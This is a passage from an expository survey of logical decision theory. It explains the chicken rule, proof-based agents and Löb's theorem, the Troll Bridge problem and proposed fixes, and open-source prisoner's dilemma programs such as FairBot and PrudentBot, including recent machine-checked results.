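Benson-Tilsen found that agents with payoff lists need something like this rule. A list guarantees the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, only if it begins with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. This amounts to playing chicken, because if PA proved that the agent would not take the ten, the agent would record the top payoff for the ten and take it. A later proof extends the result to every oracle-using agent that is certain to halt and chooses the best action in all simple games.

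The drawback of the chicken rule is that the agent deliberately keeps itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen adds that an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the rule, and that the rule does not carry over neatly to probabilities. An agent that takes any action to which it gives probability zero may instead give that action an infinitesimal probability, which is little better. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes random exploration, in which the agent takes each action occasionally, as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that reason with probabilities. Exploration gives the agent evidence about actions it would normally avoid, but the agent has to take some bad actions to get it.

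The chicken rule also makes other reasoning faults more dangerous. If a false axiom lets an agent prove that it will never do some terrible thing, the rule requires it to do that thing immediately. Even with a sound logic, the rule can lead to bad choices when the payoff depends on whether that logic is consistent.

### When proof-based agents choose well

An agent can get much the same protection without an explicit chicken rule by starting with the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that checks the actions in turn and takes the first one that PA proves will lead to the best outcome. If there is none, it moves on to the second-best outcome, and so on. *A different angle on UDT* points out that this order makes spurious proofs harmless. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would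 then either take that action, making PA unsound, or take another that provably leads to the best outcome.

This is proof-based decision theory. The version written in provability logic, the logic of the □ symbol, is also called modal UDT. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which picks the action one would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran studied games where PA can prove that the payoff depends only on the action taken. They proved that for every such game, there are true axioms that, when added to PA, let these agents get the best outcome any agent could. The proof adds the correct table of actions and outcomes as an axiom. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a stronger version, in which the agent does at least as well as any given rival if the agent's axioms can prove what the rival does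 and what outcome the rival gets. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that a sufficiently strong statement of consistency can replace the special axioms. The statement comes from a series that begins with "PA is consistent" and "PA does not prove that PA is inconsistent". The result also holds for agents with the chicken rule.

The theorem supplies a strong enough logic for each game, but no single logic is strong enough for every game. For any proof-based agent, one can write a game that computes what that agent would do and gives a lower payoff to any program that does the same. The agent always gets the lower payoff in that game, while a very simple program gets the higher one.

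The theorem also doesn't cover games that depend on predictions. Suppose an agent wins one game if PA proves that it goes left, and another if PA proves that it goes right. A program that always goes left wins the first game, and one that always goes right wins the second, but no proof-based agent can win both. If PA were inconsistent, all the agent's proof searches would succeed in both games, so it would do the same thing in each. PA therefore cannot prove that the agent behaves differently in the two games without also proving its own consistency.

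These theorems call an agent "best" by comparing it with other agents, but we often want to know whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein proposed that an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the outcome occurs if the agent takes the action, and PA does not prove that the agent refrains from it. When every action leads to some outcome in this sense, the proof-based agent takes the action with the best outcome. Fallenstein called this result rather trivial, and found a game where the definition gives a definite answer that seems wrong.

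### Ranking counterfactuals by length of proof

Spurious proofs might be detectable by their length. When Slepnev published the chicken rule, a reader suggested calling a conditional "silly" if its shortest proof works by refuting its condition. Slepnev replied that someone could defeat this criterion by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, later proposed a more careful version at a MIRI workshop. In this version, if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not-ψ", then ψ is what would really happen if φ were true. Requiring a *much* shorter proof filters out ordinary spurious proofs. Once there is a short proof that the agent does not take the ten, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10" both follow in one step, so neither has a much shorter proof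 than the other.

Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample, which he set out in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and $0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so pays $10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 would presumably pay $10. But PA proves that it pays $0:

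1. Add to PA the assumption that the agent takes action 1 and does not get $0.
2. Then PA is consistent, since otherwise the payoff would be $0.
3. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves that action 1 pays $10.
4. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
5. So PA proves the assumption in line 1. Being consistent, it does not refute it, which means that PA with the assumption added is consistent.

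The enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it must be inconsistent, so PA refutes the assumption and proves that action 1, if taken, pays $0. PA has no proof that action 1 pays $10, so Garrabrant's criterion gives the wrong answer. The same thing happens if the agent searches only for proofs up to some maximum length, because the proof of $0 is then short and any proof of $10 is longer than the limit.

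Eisenstat traced the problem to line 3, which is an inference from the action back to its cause. This step is valid, but someone who asks what an action would bring about normally holds its causes fixed and considers only its effects. Researchers can do this with diagrams of physical causes by cutting the links that lead into the action, but they have no good equivalent for logical facts.

Patrick LaVictoire revived the idea with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. They assume both that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1, even though these premises contradict each other, and then compare the lengths of the proofs for each payoff. The method gets Eisenstat's example right because a payoff of $10 follows quickly from the code, while proving $0 takes longer and requires Gödel's theorem. Eisenstat then found a counterexample to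 this version too.

*Counterfactual Induction* later built counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. But *Troll Bridge* argues that such counterfactuals essentially generalise the chicken rule and share its weakness.

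## Troll Bridge: an agent that reasons about its own inconsistency

The chicken rule protects an agent with a sound logic from ordinary spurious proofs, but Sam Eisenstat found that the agent can still refuse a good action because of a proof that depends on that refusal. His counterexample to proof-length counterfactuals was an early case of this problem. Abram Demski gave the fullest account in *Troll Bridge* (2019). He credits the results to Eisenstat and, less confidently, the story to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

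### The bridge and the proof

An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll knows the agent's source code and will blow up the bridge, with the agent on it, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the basic version, the dumb reason is that the agent's logic, PA, is inconsistent. The agent can also stay off the bridge and take a worse route through a stream. The payoffs are:

- +10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
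- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
- 0 if the agent does not cross

Almost every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so the bridge is presumably safe.

The agent takes the action with the highest payoff that PA can prove. Staying off the bridge always pays 0, so this comes down to one rule: cross if PA proves that crossing pays +10, and otherwise stay. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason like this:

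1. Suppose that PA proves φ.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Its rule lets it cross only if PA proves that crossing pays +10.
4. So PA proves both that crossing pays −10 and that crossing pays +10. These can both be true only if the agent does not cross, so PA proves that it does not cross.
5. PA can also verify that the proof in line 3 exists and can read the agent's rule, so PA proves that the agent does cross.
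6. So PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. Lines 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. This is φ.

PA has now proved that if φ is provable, then φ is true, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove that crossing yields +10, so the agent does not cross the bridge.

The order of the first two lines matters. Demski's write-up first assumes that the agent crosses and then applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. A commenter pointed out that this step is not valid in general and would let PA prove its own inconsistency. The proof above avoids the problem because it applies the theorem only after discharging both assumptions.

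Demski objects to the agent's reason for refusing to cross, not to the refusal itself. An agent that acts only on proofs has to refuse, since PA cannot prove its own consistency. But the agent ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. Eisenstat made a similar point about his original example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. He argued that even someone with only weak intuitions about what would happen should be surprised by a theory that is certain of the less intuitive answer.

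### An agent that can take risks

Demski shows that an agent that reasons with probabilities also refuses to cross. Here the refusal is plainly a mistake, because the agent could decide that its logic is very likely consistent and that a payoff of +10 is worth a small risk.

This agent gives probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. It follows three rules, and the first two are a probabilistic form of the chicken rule:

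1. If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
2. If the probability of staying is 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and stay if there is a tie.

The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of rule 1. Let φ again be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument goes:

1. Suppose that PA proves φ. Then the agent is certain of φ.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It must have followed rule 1 or rule 3.
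3. It cannot have followed rule 3, because it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
4. So it followed rule 1, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if the agent crosses, it gets −10, which is φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, and the agent stays off the bridge.

The argument works for any loss, however small, because line 3 requires only that an explosion be worse than staying. Demski gives the example of a loss of 0.000001. The agent refuses to cross even then, although a one-in-a-million chance of the bridge holding would be enough to justify crossing. At those odds, the expected gain would be 0.00001 and the expected loss less than a tenth of that.

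An overly cautious agent overestimates a danger or cares too much about it, but it will take the risk if the danger becomes small enough. The agent at the bridge may think its logic is almost certainly sound, but that probability doesn't affect its choice. It evaluates crossing by asking what would be true if it crossed, and the proof has made it certain that it would cross only because its reasoning had failed. Its self-doubt therefore gives it no protection, and it would still refuse to cross if it had better evidence that its logic is sound or if the explosion were milder.

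### How a rare action magnifies doubt

Doubts about oneself can also grow without Löb's theorem. Suppose that an agent has a fault with probability ε, and let E be some event, such as the agent crossing a bridge. The probability of the fault given E is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of E. Both cannot occur more often than the fault does, so

P(fault given E) ≤ ε / P(E).

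Suppose the fault has probability 0.001 and the agent crosses only 0.002 of the time. In 100,000 decisions, it will be faulty about 100 times and cross about 200 times. If the fault always makes it cross, half of its crossings are due to the fault. An agent that knows only that it has crossed should then raise its probability of being faulty from 0.001 to 0.5. If it crossed half the time, that probability could not exceed 0.002. If the fault had no effect on crossing, the probability would stay at 0.001 however rarely the agent crossed.

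This magnification can reinforce itself. If the agent avoids crossing because it would be a bad sign, its sound versions cross less often, so faulty versions make up a larger share of crossings. In the example, once the sound versions stop crossing, every crossing indicates a fault. The agent also gets less experience of crossing, and Demski notes that an agent's beliefs about the results of actions it rarely takes are likely to be poor for this reason.

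An agent whose doubt grows in this way still weighs the risk. If it thinks there is a 0.5 chance of an explosion with a payoff of -10, crossing has an expected payoff of 0. If the explosion's payoff is only -0.000001, the expected payoff of crossing is almost 5, and the agent crosses. In the Löbian argument, by contrast, the chance of an explosion given crossing is 1 whatever the original probability of a fault, so the agent refuses in both cases. That argument also doesn't require crossing to be rare beforehand, so an agent that has crossed regularly can find the proof and stop crossing.

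### The Smoking Lesion

Demski compares Troll Bridge to the Smoking Lesion, an older problem in decision theory. Suppose that smoking is harmless but that a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Under evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Such an agent would choose not to smoke, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. This seems wrong, since avoiding cigarettes doesn't remove the lesion.

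In both Troll Bridge and the smoking lesion problem, an internal defect causes harm and also makes the agent more likely to take some action. The agent avoids the action because taking it would be a sign of the defect. Demski came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". He argues that the proof-based agent in effect follows evidential decision theory, because it adds "I cross" to its axioms and looks at what follows, much as it would with an observation.

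The comparison is weaker when it comes to evidence. People who smoke in the lesion story get cancer more often. In the basic version of Troll Bridge, no agent with a consistent logic ever gets blown up. Only a proof links crossing to disaster, and the agent would make its conclusion false by ignoring it. Demski has defended evidential decision theory against objections like the Smoking Lesion, but says his defences do not work for Troll Bridge.

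*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), which also restates Troll Bridge, describes how an agent might learn either answer about smoking. It will learn not to smoke if it observes only the results of actions it has taken, but will learn to smoke if it also finds out what the other action would have led to. An agent that refuses to cross the bridge never observes a crossing, so it would have to find out what crossing leads to from some other source.

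### Changing the default and exploring at random

A commenter on Demski's account suggested changing what the proof-based agent does when its search fails. If it crosses by default, it can cross without having proved anything, so line 3 of the original proof no longer holds. Demski replied that the troll can change too, by also blowing up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer seems to think that it controls the consistency of PA, but it still rejects crossing because of a circular argument. Likewise, if the agent in the probabilistic version crosses when the expected payoffs are equal, the troll can count that as a dumb reason. Designers could choose the default that suits a particular troll, but they would have to know about the troll in advance.

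Another possible repair is to have the agent sometimes cross at random, whatever it believes, so that it can discover whether the bridge is safe. But a random crossing is also not made because crossing is a good idea, so in this version the troll blows up the bridge on exploration rounds as well as when PA is inconsistent. The agent can then reason that if PA proved crossing to be bad, it would cross only by exploring or because of the chicken rule. The bridge would blow up in either case, so Löb's theorem applies again.

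Demski thinks exploration fails because it closely resembles the chicken rule. A stronger chicken rule would make the agent take any action whose probability falls below some small threshold, and random exploration replaces that threshold with an outside source of chance. Either way, the agent may cross the bridge for a dumb reason, which the troll punishes.

### Logical induction and policy selection

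Logical induction takes its probabilities from the prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. According to Demski, an exploring agent that uses logical induction may cross the bridge safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time it crosses for a good reason, and then find the Löbian proof and stop. He did not publish the proof for this case. If he is right, a long record of safe crossings does not keep the agent crossing, because a single proof outweighs it.

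In the earlier *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski considered an agent that makes some of its decisions before it knows too much. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its rough beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program for deciding how to act on the beliefs it will have after a longer run. This handles the five-and-ten problem and several problems in which acting on more information leaves an agent worse off, but he sketched a proof that it fails on Troll Bridge. The brief run must get longer as the agent faces later problems, since otherwise its choice of policy would not improve. Even if the run lengthens very slowly, it eventually becomes long enough to find the Löbian proof, and the agent fails.

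Paul Christiano doubted this argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth was determined to cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a statement is proved, a proof that crossing is bad would bankrupt that trader at once. But he agreed that someone should check the argument more carefully.

*passing troll bridge* (2018) followed up Christiano's question, using payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying. It concludes that the version with jumping prices probably ends up refusing to cross, and that standard logical induction seems able to fail too. Once the market has a proof of a statement, betting on that statement is a guaranteed profit, so traders can bet almost any amount on it and overwhelm a wealthy trader who disagrees. The agent therefore believes the proof and refuses to cross. This gives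 the Löbian argument the step it needs, from "there is a proof that crossing is bad" to "the agent would cross only for a dumb reason".

Limiting how much each trader can bet fixes the problem. A wealthy "enforcer" then buys shares in a successful crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents, which keeps the expected payoff of crossing above 0.505, slightly better than staying. The traders who sell to the enforcer tend to lose money, because they get about half a dollar for shares that nearly always turn out to be worth a dollar. If a proof that crossing is bad appeared, the agent would disbelieve it and cross safely. The Löbian argument therefore fails, and no such proof appears.

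The result depends on assumptions about how information about past crossings reaches the market, and on an unproved but plausible claim that the enforcer, if it starts out rich enough, will very probably stay ahead of its opponents. The post calls the solution "horribly hacky". Demski later raised a deeper objection. The agent crosses because its beliefs follow logic a little loosely. Making them follow logic more strictly would improve them by every usual standard, since it would remove opportunities to win money from the agent, but the agent would then stop crossing. Nobody has given a principled reason for an agent to follow logic loosely in this case and strictly in others.

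### Is the agent reasoning badly?

Some readers thought the agent's reasoning was sane. One argued roughly that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and so must have proved that it is consistent. On this view, the agent should not cross, because only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. She should have judged the move by its consequences before deciding what it revealed about her. The reader replied that a weak player who isn't sure of the checkmate might be wise to distrust the move. Demski conceded that if a move looks bad for independent reasons, it makes sense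 to expect more mistakes after it, but not if those expected mistakes are the only reason the move looks bad. By this test, he accepted that the agent that acts only on proofs might be reasoning sensibly. The agent that uses probabilities can't be defended this way, because it had no independent reason to think that crossing was dumb.

Another reader argued that someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent, when choosing, should consider only what crossing would cause. This seems the best diagnosis of the mistake, and Demski agreed with it, but it doesn't explain how an agent can tell the effects of its action from everything else the action implies. Eisenstat had run into the same difficulty with his original example.

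A more technical objection is that the probabilistic agent believes everything PA proves, which no real agent could do. Demski replied that the agent only needs to find this proof, which is short, and to accept the proofs it finds. A reader answered that a limited search can establish only finitely many statements, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it directly. Demski thought the existing versions of the theorem for limited searches would be enough, though he acknowledged that they need extra assumptions about which proofs the search will find.

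An agent might avoid the harmful proof by stopping its reasoning early, but it may then act on very poor beliefs. One reader said he would tell himself he was generally reasonable, cross, and think no further. Demski pointed out that an agent needs time to form sensible beliefs about anything, while the proof is short enough for the agent to find early. And if the agent wrongly decides that a line of thought is dangerous, it will never follow that line far enough to discover its mistake.

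Others say the problem is unfair, because one can always invent a situation that punishes a particular kind of agent. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* gives the example of a "mind police" that destroys any agent it judges to be using a certain decision theory. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposed two tests for telling a real Troll Bridge problem from an unfair one. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and there must be a sense in which it could simply cross safely.

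Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards without logical reasoning, shows how the tests work. A troll that punishes exploration can stop some learners from crossing, but a learner that starts out expecting crossing to go well crosses, gets its reward and keeps crossing, so the problem fails the first test. If the troll instead punishes any crossing by a learner with no record of safe crossings, no learner can begin such a record. Every crossing then blows up the bridge, so refusing to cross is the right response and the problem fails the second test.

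Demski does not think an agent is defective if it avoids the problem by ignoring logic. But he expects that a very capable learner would learn to reason logically internally, and he would want to know how it would then cross the bridge. He also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that designers may have to accept agents that fail it. He doubts that similar problems will come up often, and uses Troll Bridge mainly to test theories of counterfactuals.

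### Keeping two estimates of what crossing would bring

All these arguments use some version of the chicken rule, but removing it would expose the agent to ordinary spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common. In 2021 he suggested that the agent keep two estimates of the payoff from crossing. The first, the conditional expectation, is the payoff the agent would expect if it learned that it had crossed. This estimate must be consistent with every proof. The agent learns the second, a counterfactual expectation, from experience and uses it to choose.

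Suppose this agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing is +10. If PA proved that crossing is bad, the agent's conditional expectation would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at +10. The agent could then cross because it expected a good result, which is not a dumb reason, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore not make crossing bad, so Löb's theorem would not apply. With no proof that crossing is bad, the conditional expectation can also be +10.

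Demski argues that if the two estimates don't eventually agree, someone can offer the agent a set of bets that it will accept and that together guarantee it a loss. He therefore wants rules for learning counterfactuals that make the estimates converge in real situations but let them differ in a hypothetical one, such as the supposition that PA has proved φ. He has not found such rules. The troll could punish any agent whose estimates differ, but Demski thinks this would make the problem unwinnable, because the troll would then punish every agent that departs from evidential decision theory, and agents that follow that theory don't cross either.

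A commenter objected that whatever system produces the counterfactual expectations might work like a logic. The troll could then blow up the bridge if that system was inconsistent, and the Löbian argument would apply to it. Demski replied that he wanted the system to be too weak for this argument, with very few rules about what follows from what. But he agreed that a system without built-in logic could still learn to trust something like PA, and that with the wrong starting beliefs his proposed agent might again refuse to cross.

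## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

In the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge, an agent finds a proof that holds only because of how the agent responds to it, and does worse as a result. For two programs that read each other's code, a proof of this kind can be helpful, because it lets them cooperate in a game where standard theory predicts they won't.

### A prisoner's dilemma with open source code

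The game is the prisoner's dilemma, which two identical programs played in the discussion of logical counterfactuals. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round both players defect.

Now suppose each player submits a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium because they get 2 each, and if one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1.

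Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will defect if one player adds a space to the code. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that two economists independently invented such a program, CliqueBot, in the 1980s. One wrote it in BASIC and the other in the notation of recursion theory, so their programs would have defected against each other. A program could instead run its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

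### How FairBot cooperates with its copy

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky, 2014) describes programs that prove things about their opponent instead of running it. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects.

It is hard to guess what two copies of FairBot will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA can reason like this:

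1. Suppose that PA proves φ.
2. Then FairBot's search for a proof that its opponent cooperates succeeds.
3. So FairBot cooperates, and φ is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev, who built the first agent to fail the five-and-ten problem, also found this result.

The programs do not have to be copies of each other. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second program cooperates with the first". If PA proves A, the second program cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, a proof of B makes A true. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so it makes both true, and Löb's theorem applies to "A and B".

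Critch (2016) argues in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. Someone who objects that a FairBot would earn more by defecting while its copy cooperated is holding the copy's action fixed, but that action depends on a proof about the first FairBot.

FairBot does well because it searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, is FairBot with the two actions swapped, so the same argument shows that it defects against its copy. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this point in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan (2026). The argument works whichever action is called "cooperate", so the designer has to make the program look for the good outcome.

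In 2022 Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, you defect", and they mistakenly expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that it defects against every opponent once its search is long enough. If the program proves the conditional, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the conditional true whatever the opponent does. The five-and-ten problem involves the same kind of spurious proof.

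### Searches that have to stop

FairBot as defined above needs an oracle, because no program can search through infinitely many proofs and then report that it found none. Critch studied a version that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what this version does against a copy of itself, and at first nobody gave the right answer with a valid argument. Most expected both searches to end without finding a proof.

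A limit might seem to break the argument, since Löb's theorem requires the system to verify its own proofs and each verification takes space. Critch proved a version of the theorem that keeps track of length. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most *n* characters", and let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Suppose that the system proves, for every *k*,

□_f(*k*) p(*k*) → p(*k*),

where f is a computable function that grows fast enough. Then there is a threshold above which the system proves p(*k*) for every *k*.

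The "fast enough" condition is easy to meet. A single proof in the system covers every *k* above the threshold, and applying it to a particular *k* adds little more than the digits of *k*. The proof's length therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of *k*, while the search limit grows with *k*, so for large *k* the proof fits within the limit. Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and must search further when the other's code is longer.

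If the limit is too low, both programs defect and get 1 each. This failure is fairly harmless, because a FairBot that misses a proof loses the benefit of cooperating but never cooperates with a defector.

### What FairBot tolerates

FairBot's choice depends on what its opponent does, not on the details of its opponent's code, so it can cooperate with versions of itself in other programming languages. Barasz and colleagues found that two FairBots can also cooperate despite some differences in their logic. They cooperate even if one uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, because the proof they need uses only what the two systems share.

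FairBot is less tolerant of small differences in behaviour. If an opponent cooperates only 95% of the time, FairBot cannot prove that it will cooperate, so FairBot always defects against it. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers in this field use "robust" only in an intuitive sense, and that it is unclear how harshly a program should punish an opponent for defecting 5% more often.

A proof that the opponent will cooperate also protects FairBot only if its logic is sound, meaning that whatever the logic proves is true. Barasz and colleagues state this assumption when they claim that FairBot never cooperates with a defector, "presuming that Peano Arithmetic is sound". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the result and assumes soundness in the step from provable cooperation to actual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues assume soundness at first and later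 prove it for their own system, using mathematics stronger than that system.

If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that every opponent cooperates. Oesterheld (2022) observes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that programs like FairBot would then always cooperate. A program that always defects would get 3 against each of them, and they would get 0. CliqueBot would be unaffected, because it only compares two pieces of text. FairBot tolerates differences in code, but only by relying on its axioms.

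FairBot can also cooperate with a defector when its logic is consistent but has a false axiom. Suppose that FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and meets an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1. The false axiom implies that PA proves 0 = 1, so FairBot proves that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperates. The opponent defects because PA does not in fact prove 0 = 1.

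This trick needs an opponent that can determine the result of an unlimited proof search. If the opponent is an ordinary program that always finishes, PA can prove what it does by following its run step by step. A system that includes PA and also proves the opposite is inconsistent, so consistency is enough protection against ordinary programs. But FairBot may not detect an inconsistency. If a programmer adds the false axiom "this opponent cooperates", FairBot finds a one-line proof and cooperates. The proof that would expose the error may be far longer than FairBot's search limit.

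### PrudentBot and failed searches

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get a payoff of 3. Barasz and colleagues think this is a fault, arguing that many things in the world behave like CooperateBot, such as a cold virus that "refrains" from making its host sicker, and that nobody feels obliged to repay them. Oesterheld is less sure, because a strategic opponent might pick its program at random from several, including CooperateBot and some that check how you treat CooperateBot.

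PrudentBot avoids the fault with a further check. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second proof requires PA+1 when the opponent is FairBot, because FairBot defects only if its search for a PA proof fails. Proving that any such search fails would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, and defects against CooperateBot.

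Programs with limited searches face a similar difficulty. A proof that a search of *k* characters fails may be longer than *k* characters, so another program with the same limit may not find it. Duclaux and colleagues show that for some failed searches, any proof of the failure must exceed the limit. For example, a program might cooperate if it proves that it defects, and otherwise defect. If the logic is sound, the search fails and the program defects. A proof of this within the limit would make the program cooperate, so there can't be one.

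### Machine-checked results

DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a later name for FairBot with a limited search. In 2022 Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when it plays CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, at every search limit, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates:

1. Swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code, and the result is CupodBot.
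2. The proof system treats the two actions alike, so the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length.
3. A search by DupocBot therefore succeeds exactly when the swapped search by CupodBot does, and the two programs take opposite actions.
4. DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates, since in a sound system it never cooperates with a defector.

The proof depends on the system being designed to be symmetrical in this way. If one action had a shorter name than the other, a proof might fit just within the length limit but become too long with the actions swapped.

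Duclaux and colleagues also checked the whole framework in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove that the system can verify its own short proofs with limited resources, which earlier work had assumed in a stronger form. Readers still have to trust Lean and the ten definitions that specify what the theorems are about.

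The library covers 78 pairings among twelve programs and settles 69. The other nine depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that a system has no contradiction up to a given length. In one of these, DupocBot meets a program that cooperates with everything except CupodBot. The opponent will cooperate, but only because it searches for a proof that it faces CupodBot and finds none. DupocBot would have to prove, within its own limit, that this search fails.

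### When programs see only part of each other

All these results assume that each program sees exactly the code its opponent will run, which is why LaVictoire and colleagues call the setting artificial. If the opponent runs different code, a correct proof about the code it showed may not predict what it does.

Duclaux and colleagues relax the assumption that a program knows which opponent it faces. In their extended game, a program receives a probability distribution over possible opponents. A modified DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the candidates it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level of caution, α. A defector can exploit this version even if the logic is sound, because the real opponent may not be among the candidates proved to cooperate.

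In an experiment with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it can identify its opponent exactly. They calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. At α = 0.8, with signals based on how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At α = 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 with signals based on code similarity. At α = 1, cooperation required full transparency.

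The sharp thresholds depend partly on how one treats the open pairings. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the relevant proofs do not fit within the search limit. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but not at a single threshold.

They also proved, more generally, that if each player can change what its program does without changing the information the other program receives, the game has only its ordinary equilibrium outcome, in which both defect. Partial information can therefore support cooperation only if it includes something about what the opponent will do.

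### Simulating the opponent instead

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proofs may be impossible to find in practice if the opponent is, say, a large neural network. Proofs are also a poor fit for agents that reason with probabilities. According to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, when MIRI moved from proofs to probabilistic prediction, it partly solved the problem of self-trust but lost cooperation through Löb's theorem.

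Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, modifies the idea of simulating the opponent and copying its move so that the simulations end. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against itself and copies the opponent's move. When two copies of the program meet, they simulate each other in a chain until one simulated copy cooperates without running another simulation. Every copy above it in the chain then cooperates too. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

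A program that always defects gets 1 + 2ε on average against Oesterheld's program, so with the payoffs used here, defecting does worse than cooperating if ε is below one half. A smaller ε takes more computing time, because a chain has (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 9 for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01.

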